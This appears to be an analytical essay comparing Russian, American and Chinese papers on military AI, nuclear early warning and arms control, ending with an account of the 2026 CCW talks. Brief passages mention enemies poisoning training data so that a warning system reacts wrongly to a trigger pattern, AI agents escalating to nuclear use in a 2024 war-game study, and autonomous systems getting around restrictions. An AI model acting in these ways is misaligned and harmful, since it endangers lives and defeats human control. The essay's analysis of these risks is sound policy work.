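Scharre calls today's systems brittle, meaning they can do well in one setting but break down when conditions change slightly. Training cannot fully solve this, because armies have almost no data from real wars. Waymo's self-driving cars had driven over 10 million miles on public roads, but no army can practise war that way. He also sees a danger in machines that follow their instructions exactly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane. When the Soviets did so, the Americans changed their minds, but a machine with the same instructions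 would have attacked.

Scharre denies that the rivalry over AI resembles earlier arms races, in which countries spent ever larger sums on battleships or nuclear weapons without gaining a clear advantage. He points out that companies do most of the innovating and armies try to adopt the results. He still fears a race to the bottom on safety, in which each side cuts testing short to field its system first. Kozyulin, by contrast, writes of an "unfolding global race of military technologies", but much of what he describes is missiles and spacecraft. His figure for American military spending on AI is one agency's plan to invest up to $2 billion over about five years. That is a small part of American military research spending, and it fits Scharre's view better than Kozyulin's.

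In *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026), Luba Zatsepina thinks competition in AI increasingly resembles an arms race. The paper relies mainly on official statements and other scholars' work, which are better evidence of governments' fear of falling behind than of how much they spend.

The Chinese paper is closer to Scharre's on speed. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association expects "flash wars" once hypersonic weapons and drone swarms arrive, because people will be too slow to take part. It cites a simulated air battle from 2016 in which a program reacted 250 times faster than a human brain. Scharre takes his warning from the stock market, where trading algorithms helped to wipe nearly 10 percent off American share prices within minutes in May 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but in war, Scharre writes, "there are no referees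 to call time out". He wants states to build their own circuit breakers. The association writes that combat between autonomous systems "might be the only way out" and that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers, but it does not explain how both can be true.

The association also expects AI to predict the outcome of wars more accurately. Spindel infers that states would then fight only when they expected to win, which could make war rarer. But a government that trusts a forecast of victory has more reason to attack. The association draws neither conclusion and pays more attention to open legal questions, such as who is responsible for an unlawful attack and how to tell that an attack is imminent. The question of imminence matters in nuclear crises, though the Chinese paper does not discuss nuclear deterrence.

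Spindel's introduction to the papers misattributes several points. She writes that all three authors agree on the promise of AI in nuclear early warning, but only Scharre discusses it, and he has strong reservations. She credits Kozyulin with concerns about "hyperwar" and a "battlefield singularity", but he uses neither term. Both are in Scharre's paper, where he attributes "hyperwar" to American writers and "battlefield singularity" to Chinese ones. She also attributes the line about referees to all three authors, but it appears only in Scharre's paper.

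Her most serious mistake is to claim that Kozyulin warns of an arms race driven by AI in nuclear early warning. She appears to rely on a sentence about cheap drones that escort combat aircraft, which he expects rivals to counter with better air defence and early warning. Kozyulin revised his paper after the workshop, so she may have worked from a different draft. She is more reliable on submarines and precision strikes. She improves on his discussion of asymmetric responses by suggesting that a threatened state might raise its alert level or let subordinates launch without further orders. These steps would be quicker and cheaper than building a Poseidon, and more likely to cause an accidental war.

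### Who judges the warning

Kozyulin thinks using AI to assess threats would make unintended conflict more likely. His argument that work can pass to machines without anyone's approval applies here too. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to assess a threat, and the decision to hand that task to software may be "a purely technical unwitting one". This argument depends on AI, so it is more relevant to his subject than anything he writes about missiles, but he gives no example of such a decision.

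Scharre's paper supplies some of the missing evidence. People tend to trust machines too much (automation bias). In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft, although people were in the loop. In an experiment with a simulated fire, participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after hearing that it was broken. An army could therefore keep a person formally in charge and still leave the judgement to a machine.

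The classic counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. Petrov judged that the system was malfunctioning, and the satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. Scharre fears that an officer using a more complex and opaque system would be less ready to doubt it. Engineers also could not easily train a system to recognise a surprise nuclear attack, because they have no examples to train it on.

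Karasev says Russia's posture allows it to launch on warning, before enemy warheads land, so a false alarm could be fatal. He argues that better analysis of sensor data by AI would reduce that risk and give leaders more time. But he warns that an enemy could plant misleading data during training, so that the system reacts wrongly when it later meets a certain pattern. He cites the researchers Altmann and Sauer, who argue that when strategic stability is at stake, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing".

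Zatsepina's main concern is that a system could misread an adversary even when it works as designed. Western deterrence relies on the threat of a response. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" and includes preventive action and deliberate ambiguity. Software built on one side's assumptions might mistake the other side's signals for preparations to attack. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in its nuclear forces. She cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which AI agents playing war games tended to escalate and in some cases used nuclear weapons. She calls such experiments limited and stylised. The models of 2024 are also a weak guide to current ones.

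Russian statements about nuclear launch leave the final decision to people. In 2021 experts at a Defence Ministry research centre wrote that decisions on strategic nuclear forces should "definitely" draw on AI for analysis, with officials making the final choice. Their advice does not bind the government. Zatsepina finds an apparent consensus in Russian military and political circles that humans should keep full control, but also a debate about automating parts of early warning and command.

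In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States would never leave a decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, and he urged Russia and China to declare the same. Stefanovich considers the American campaign "rather cynical", because the United States itself wants AI in its nuclear systems and employs private companies to put it there. He does not argue for letting machines launch nuclear weapons.

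A machine would have difficulty doing so under current Russian arrangements. Kristensen and colleagues write that only Putin, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov and Valery Gerasimov are believed to hold the briefcases used to authorise a launch, and that one of the other two must countersign Putin's order. This protects the final decision, but Kozyulin worries about an earlier stage. Two men could sign the order in good faith based on a warning that no human had properly examined.

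## Kozyulin's arms control proposals and Russia's record in negotiations

Kozyulin calls for international regulation "to compel the military AI to follow human laws", but none of the four proposals that follow would compel anyone to act. They ask states to agree on a definition and then to share more information about the weapons they continue to build.

### Four proposals and a definition

Kozyulin first proposes that experts agree on what "military artificial intelligence" means. In his paper for the United Nations volume, he describes AI as a "qualitative improvement to known types of weapons" rather than a new type of weapon. It gives existing weapons autonomy, better sensors and reliable communications. If a drone with AI is still a drone, states can handle it as they have long handled tanks and aircraft, so his second proposal is to apply the traditional tools of transparency and confidence-building.

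The other two proposals describe what that would involve. States would publish data on new unmanned systems in their air, land, sea and underwater arsenals. The model is the Vienna Document, under which states also share their plans for deploying weapons within a set zone. States would also share data on demonstrations of new remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, and give prior notice of certain military activities.

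The definition would let diplomats start from categories they already use instead of arguing for years about what counts as intelligence. But it leaves out software that is not part of any weapon, such as a program that drafts options for a general staff or assesses a missile warning. Nothing in the proposals would prevent, or even reveal, the unnoticed handover to machines that Kozyulin fears.

"Unmanned" is also a poor stand-in for AI. The exchange would include a remotely piloted aircraft with no AI but exclude a crewed warship with the highly automated Aegis system. The word "new" causes more trouble. If AI improves known weapons, as Kozyulin's definition implies, it will often arrive as a software update to a drone that the army has already reported, and his data exchange would miss it. His list of arsenals also omits space, which is odd given his worries about unmanned spacecraft.

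The exchange would still cover some of the weapons he fears most. The United States would have to report vessels like the Sea Hunter, and Russia would have to report Poseidon. These reports would reassure a rival that suspected something worse than the truth. But if the US Navy really had enough unmanned vessels to follow every Russian submarine, accurate figures would confirm Moscow's fears.

Kozyulin does not propose a ban, a limit on numbers or a minimum degree of human control over an attack. He also does not propose inspections, so states would have to trust one another's declarations. He does not say who should take part. He wants transparency about "global military activities", but the Vienna Document is European, so including China and other countries outside Europe would require a new agreement. These gaps make the proposals weak but also easier to accept.

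### What an exchange would reveal about one drone

Under Kozyulin's scheme, a government whose army introduces a new loitering munition would declare the type, the number it holds and where it plans to deploy them. It might invite foreign officers to a demonstration to see the drone's size and watch it hit a target. It would also announce a large exercise in advance.

A neighbour would then know whether the army across the border had a few dozen drones for trials or several thousand for a war. Advance notice of exercises might matter even more, because a massive drone launch could be a ground for nuclear use under Russia's doctrine. Russia and its neighbours therefore both have good reason to make sure Moscow knows beforehand that a launch is an exercise.

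But the neighbour would not learn to what extent the software chooses the target. At the demonstration, a drone following a target picked by its operator would look the same as one that found the target by itself. The visitors could ask, but they could not check the answer, and it might be out of date within a week because engineers can load new software without changing the airframe, the number of drones or their base. Even the wreckage of Russia's V2U drones did not settle the question, and a foreign ministry would learn much less from a line in a table.

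The numbers would also go out of date quickly. Tables of holdings suit tanks, which an army keeps for decades, but Russia uses up thousands of cheap drones a month. At that rate, production capacity would be more informative than stockpiles, and Kozyulin does not ask for production figures.

### The remedies in the American and Chinese papers

Paul Scharre's American paper explains why the drone's software is the hard part to verify. States can check whether a rival is keeping to a treaty by watching its ships and missiles, but AI systems are software and "not observable in the same way". Scharre thinks states may still find other ways to verify some rules, though he does not name any.

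He also distinguishes the stages at which states have controlled weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits access to the underlying technology. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions don't restrict the technology but forbid countries to make, stockpile or use the weapons. Other agreements forbid only certain uses, or cap the number of weapons a state may hold in peacetime. Limiting access would probably fail with AI, because researchers publish their papers openly and anyone can download trained models. Scharre compares arms control for AI as a whole to arms control for industrialisation. He is more hopeful about rules on particular uses, and points out that states concluded treaties on industrial weapons in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, with mixed success.

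The remedy he trusts most, which needs no treaty, is for armies to test their systems better and keep people in overall control of them. He thinks they have a selfish reason to do so, since a weapon that escapes control or that an enemy can hack is of little use to its owner. But if he is right about a race to the bottom on safety, this incentive would be weakest where it matters most. Good testing also would not solve the problem Kozyulin raises, because a Poseidon that worked perfectly and obeyed every order would frighten other countries just as much.

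The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quotes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who expects an "algorithm race" between AI powers like the nuclear race of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on arms, but the association thinks a similar agreement on algorithms is unlikely "given the current state of major power relations". It also cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who says AI weapons may be too advantageous to give up and that states would struggle to define them or monitor compliance. The association suggests modest remedies, with countries using confidence-building measures and restraining themselves, and guidelines growing out of practice under the leadership of the United Nations.

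Better relations between the great powers would remove the obstacle the association identifies, but not the one Scharre identifies. Kozyulin avoids much of both obstacles by asking states to count hardware, which they know how to do, without giving anything up. All three papers recommend confidence-building measures, but only Kozyulin's specifies what states should exchange. This is the most useful thing about his proposals, even if they cover the easier part of the problem.

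### What Moscow wants and what Kozyulin wants

Russia opposes a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the military powers that consider existing humanitarian law sufficient.

There is a reasonable case for this view. The law already covers attacks with any weapon, so a commander who sends a machine into a town knowing that it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is breaking the law, whether a person or software controls it. New rules would also need a workable definition of autonomous weapons. The Red Cross, however, says that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons. Campaigners say the weapons can behave unpredictably, and a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do can hardly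 judge whether an attack with it is lawful. The dispute is therefore partly about how much a commander must know about the software before using it, and a new rule could help settle that.

Russia also has interests that have little to do with legal doctrine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Russia and the other leading developers want fewer restrictions. Anna Nadibaidze's finding that Russia is partly motivated by a wish to catch up also suggests that it would resist limits, but less clearly. A country that is behind could gain from a treaty that held back the leader, but the treaty could also keep it in second place. For Russia, the rules might also restrict drones that it is already using in Ukraine.

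Kozyulin's position has moved closer to Moscow's since he called for regulation in 2020. At a seminar that the PIR Center held with MGIMO on 2 April 2026, he ruled out a ban and said that states must first determine whether the existing legal framework is sufficient, because any further steps depend on the answer (PIR Center, 2026). He saw "a certain stagnation" in the international discussion and hoped that the CCW could become the best place for that discussion.

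The English report of the seminar is confusing on this last point because it calls the weapons "LAS", "ALS" and "SALW" in turn, evidently meaning LAWS each time. "SALW" normally stands for small arms and light weapons, so a reader might think Kozyulin wanted the CCW to discuss those instead. The report also calls the CCW the "Conference on Inhumane Weapons".

Kozyulin was firmest about responsibility. He said that AI is only a tool and that behind it are people such as a communications operator or an IT specialist, so "the responsibility for killing people using these systems lies solely with humans". This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same talk that people have begun to carry out commands issued by AI, and with his 2020 warning that machines could take over decisions unnoticed. If the warning was right, a court could blame an operator who had no real chance to prevent an attack,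 while the people who designed and bought the system escaped blame. Kozyulin said that humans keep "indirect control", but the seminar report does not explain how much control that is.

One commentator, Yulia Tseshkovskaya, disagreed with him, at least by implication. Tseshkovskaya, who sits on the PIR Center's advisory board and works for the company Evocargo, warned that AI may mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that human values are extremely hard to describe in terms a machine can use. She added that the more autonomous a system becomes, the more cleverly it gets around restrictions, which is hard to reconcile with calling it merely a tool.

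### Geneva, November 2026

Seven months later, the CCW's members had a chance to justify Kozyulin's hope when they met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 November. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. The Straits Times also quotes a Human Rights Watch official as saying that Britain, Germany and France wanted negotiations that left the legal status open. Russia had not publicly stated its position.

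Russia began by disputing who could speak. In the week before the conference, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that Russia would agree to proceed only if observer organisations spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". If any member state complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end.

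Russia's conditions on observers were aimed at the European Union, an observer since 1995, which has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. A Russian representative accused the EU of abusing its status to politicise the discussion. Ireland replied that the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States, Britain and Panama also objected. Russia had little to gain in substance, since all 27 EU members belong to the CCW and could condemn the war in their own names. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, but this part of his account quotes delegates' statements in open session.

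Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference itself on the Monday. The members still discussed autonomous weapons that week, and a large majority wanted binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters at the halfway point, about three quarters of the 128 members. Reuters put the number at "some 100". A majority of that size could have won a vote in most UN bodies, but not in the CCW.

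Delegations then argued over the proposal's wording, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they have not agreed. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and an "instrument" instead of a "protocol". On Friday afternoon, the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and nobody seemed to know what it meant. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, describes Russia repeatedly taking the floor that day with objections and minor amendments, while Russian and American delegates huddled around Thöni as the deadline approached.

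The talks continued into Saturday morning. By Løvold's account, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then any presumption that the talks would lead to a protocol. At about two o'clock, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both had been removed. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

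Løvold gives the only detailed account of that night. The meeting was closed, and he was writing for an organisation that wants states to make a treaty in another forum. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, also reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Thöni says that "some countries" objected to the word "negotiate", without naming them. Russia's conduct in the open sessions makes Løvold's account believable but does not confirm what its delegation said in the closed meeting.

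The American role in the outcome is less clear. Løvold blames both countries in his headline and writes that both got what they had sought. But the United States had asked for five years and an expressly non-binding agreement. It got two years and a text that leaves the legal status open, which is closer to what Britain, Germany and France reportedly wanted. In Løvold's account of the last hours, every specific objection comes from Russia. The United States had resisted binding rules before that, however, and he describes it gradually weakening the text alongside Russia, so it may have had no need to object once Russia was doing so.

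The importance of the lost words is also debatable. A mandate to "negotiate" would not have obliged Russia to accept anything, because the result would still have needed its consent. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, since those words described the instrument's purpose. Thöni nevertheless told AFP that the coming talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded, according to ABC News, that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

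Kozyulin wanted the CCW to remain the forum, and it will until 2028. Some supporters of binding rules have lost patience with it. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW, as governments had done for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. No single country could veto such a treaty, so its rules could be much stricter, but they would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.
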